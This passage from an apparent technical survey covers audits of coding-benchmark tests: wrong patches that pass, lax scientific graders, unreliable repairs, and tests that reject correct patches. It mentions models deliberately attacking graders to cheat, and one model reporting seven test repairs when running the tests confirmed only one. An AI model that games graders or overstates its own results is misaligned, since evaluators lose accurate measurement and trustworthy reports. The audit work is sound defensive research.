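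Rajan counted 9 of 384 sampled patches as wrong (2.3%, 95% interval 1.2% to 4.4%) in Open-SWE-Traces, a newer collection by NVIDIA. In two of the nine cases, the tests covered only unrelated work that the maintainers had combined with the fix, so a patch could ignore the issue completely and still earn the reward.

Language models made the final judgments in these training-data audits, and no person labelled the cases. Rajan considers the numbers to be lower bounds, because the inputs may have missed some errors and the review left out many doubtful cases.

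DeepSWE had the widest gap between the number of patches that differed from the reference and the number that were wrong. Rajan examined 1,344 accepted patches by five of the highest-scoring models, and 542 of them (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement in the task description. Two models reviewed the differences separately, and both labelled the same 47 patches as wrong. In a stricter review, 12 of these were confirmed wrong (0.9% of the accepted patches), 20 were found harmless and 15 were left undecided.

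TestJack refuted 43.5% of the accepted patches on DeepSWE, which is close to Rajan's 40% but nearly fifty times Rajan's 0.9%. The comparison is rough because the two audits used different patches and Rajan used a later version of the benchmark. But Rajan's two rates came from the same patches and tests, and they varied with which differences counted as errors. Anyone who quotes one of these rates should say how the auditors decided which differences to count.

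### Repairing the tests

Once auditors find a wrong patch that passes, they can add a test to reject it. Rajan had a language model write such tests for the tasks the first attack had flagged, then ran each test on the task's reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch.

The failures came from ordinary mistakes in the tests. One test imported a class incorrectly, another passed the same argument twice, and another checked for the opposite of what the function's documentation describes. Running new tests on the reference catches such mistakes with little effort, and several of the teams in earlier sections did this.

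A test that passes on the reference patch may still fail to reject the wrong patch. Rajan first had another language model read the test and judge whether it would reject the wrong patch, and later checked these verdicts by running the tests. Rajan could check 61 verdicts that a test would reject the wrong patch, and 31 were right. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference patch, and in 16 it passed on both patches.

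These mistakes greatly affected the final result. In the run without a check on the reference, the model reported repairing the tests for 7 of 8 exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. The paper's June version reported 9 successful repairs out of 11, a result the November version withdraws.

Rajan then accepted a repair only if the new test, when run, passed on the reference and failed on the wrong patch. Models wrote such a test for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith. Language models can therefore write most of these tests, provided someone runs them on both patches.

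### Mutating the output instead of the program

An ordinary mutant can survive because no test input reaches the change or because the checks are too lax. An auditor can examine the checks alone by altering the program's output instead of its code. In the shipping example, the auditor would give the test a fee of 6 where the reference returned 5 and see whether the test fails.

Rajan did this for 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark in which agents produce scientific results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan spoiled the reference solutions' results in 780 ways, for instance by scaling the values, adding noise, shuffling the rows or cutting off part of the data. Rajan then ran each spoiled result through the task's real grader, and neither step required a language model.

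For 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong result whose error exceeded the task's stated precision. Four graders accepted results that were scaled or corrupted by more than that precision allowed. A fifth checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to tables with meaningless entries elsewhere.

Direct attacks had not exposed any of these five graders. Rajan had asked a model to cheat on the benchmark's tasks in single attempts, and every attempt against these five failed. An agent given an hour per task and told to try several kinds of attack scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished, including the tasks for four of these graders.

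The two methods target different faults. An attacker usually has to produce an acceptable result without knowing the right one, so it looks for a shortcut. A mutated output is made by altering the right result, so it can reveal a tolerance that is too wide or a value that nobody checks. These faults still matter in training, where Egashira and colleagues saw a plateau with a verifier that accepted near misses.

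Rajan fixed four of the five graders so that they rejected all the spoiled results and still accepted the reference. The fifth accepted a map whose values were all about a third too high. Fixing it requires an expert to decide how much error the scientific method allows, which can't be determined from mutation or the reference solution.

### Tests that reject correct patches

False rejections were the original reason for creating SWE-bench Verified, but the review left many of them in place. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

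| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| The tests check for something the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the maintainers invented while writing their fix. The issue doesn't mention the name, so a correct patch fails unless it happens to use the same one. In another, the maintainers fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

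The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The 362 tasks that were not chosen may also contain flaws.

OpenAI also found that several models had memorised parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning referred to a later version of the project that contained the required name. Memorisation may also have affected Rajan's attacks. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference patch, 28 of its 91 accepted patches still matched it, though some of these may have been the shortest fix.

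OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An automated search picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents then classed 200 as broken, while a review by five engineers per task found 249. The main problems were tests that are too strict, descriptions that omit or misstate a requirement, and tests that check too little.

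Tests that check too little were the main problem in only 4.1% of the tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. These figures don't necessarily contradict TestJack, which refuted 29.2% of the accepted patches on the same benchmark, because TestJack's figure is a share of patches rather than tasks. The engineers could also give a task several labels, and the 9.4% includes only tasks for which this label was the most common. Both reviews examined only suspicious tasks, and a suite that accepts wrong patches may not have looked suspicious.

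False rejections also change the false acceptance rates implied by TestJack's results, because those rates were calculated by counting every rejected attempt as wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests rejected 195 attempts. If half of those were correct, the implied false acceptance rate would be 38% instead of 24%.

A fair test of a suite therefore needs both correct and incorrect patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) provides pools of each for 619 tasks. Its strictest measure counts a suite as successful only if it detects the original bug, rejects every incorrect patch and accepts every correct one. A test that fails to run counts against the suite. This avoids a mistake in Rajan's early experiments, where tests that had crashed or not run went on to the next stage as if they had passed.

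### Coverage and mutation scores for the same tasks

None of these audits compares the coverage or mutation score of a task's original tests with the rate at which they accept wrong patches. PatchDiff, UTBoost and Rajan's audit use neither metric to judge the tests, and TestJack uses both only to find places worth examining. Two other studies of SWE-bench Verified come closer because they use coverage and mutants to write new tests and then count the patches those tests reject.

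Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, first had GPT-5 write additional tests from the issue and the reference patch. They then added tests for lines related to the patch that no test had run. Finally, they had the model write plausible but wrong versions of the reference patch and added tests to reject those that survived. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had submitted and the original tests had accepted (19.8%). They also measured the effect of each stage:

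| Tests added to the original suite | Tasks on which an accepted patch now failed | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Additional tests, without either metric | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Also tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Also tests for surviving mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

The mutation stage added tests on many more tasks than the coverage stage did, even though the coverage stage came first. This agrees with the selection experiment on Java bugs, in which mutants were most useful once coverage could no longer guide the selection. But about 70% of the fall in scores came from simply asking a model for more tests. The researchers did not try the mutation stage without the coverage stage, so the order may have affected how much each contributed.

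The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose new tests were too strict because they depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026, *Probe to Generate*) mutated only the functions that the reference patch had changed, using both fixed operators and a language model. At least one mutant survived the original tests on 77% of the 500 tasks. For 211 tasks (42%), they then generated tests that passed on the reference and failed on a surviving mutant. For the other tasks with surviving mutants, those mutants may have been equivalent to the reference, or the model may have failed to write a suitable test.

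The new tests raised line coverage of the patched code by 10.8 percentage points and branch coverage by 9.5, and lowered the scores of the ten best agents by 4.2% to 9.0%. The original tests had therefore left some of the patched code unexecuted, which a coverage report could have shown. These figures are averages over many tasks, so they don't show whether the tasks with the lowest coverage also had the most wrong patches.

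Estimates of how many accepted SWE-bench Verified patches are wrong still differ widely. Yu and colleagues rejected 19.8% of accepted patches with SWE-ABS, but only about 1% of the same patches with UTBoost's tests. On other patches, Wang and colleagues estimated 11% and TestJack refuted 7.6%. No metric can match all of these figures, so anyone checking whether coverage or mutation scores predict false acceptances first has to decide what counts as a wrong patch.

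Tests based on mutants may also miss most of the errors that agents make on harder tasks. Yao and colleagues applied SWE-ABS to three benchmarks, including DeepSWE, and its tests rejected only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack had refuted. The comparison favored TestJack, which had access to each attempt before generating its tests and whose own verdicts served as the standard. But when TestJack, like SWE-ABS, generated tests for each task without access to any attempts, those tests caught only 13.4%, so most of the errors it reported were found only after it examined the agents' submissions.
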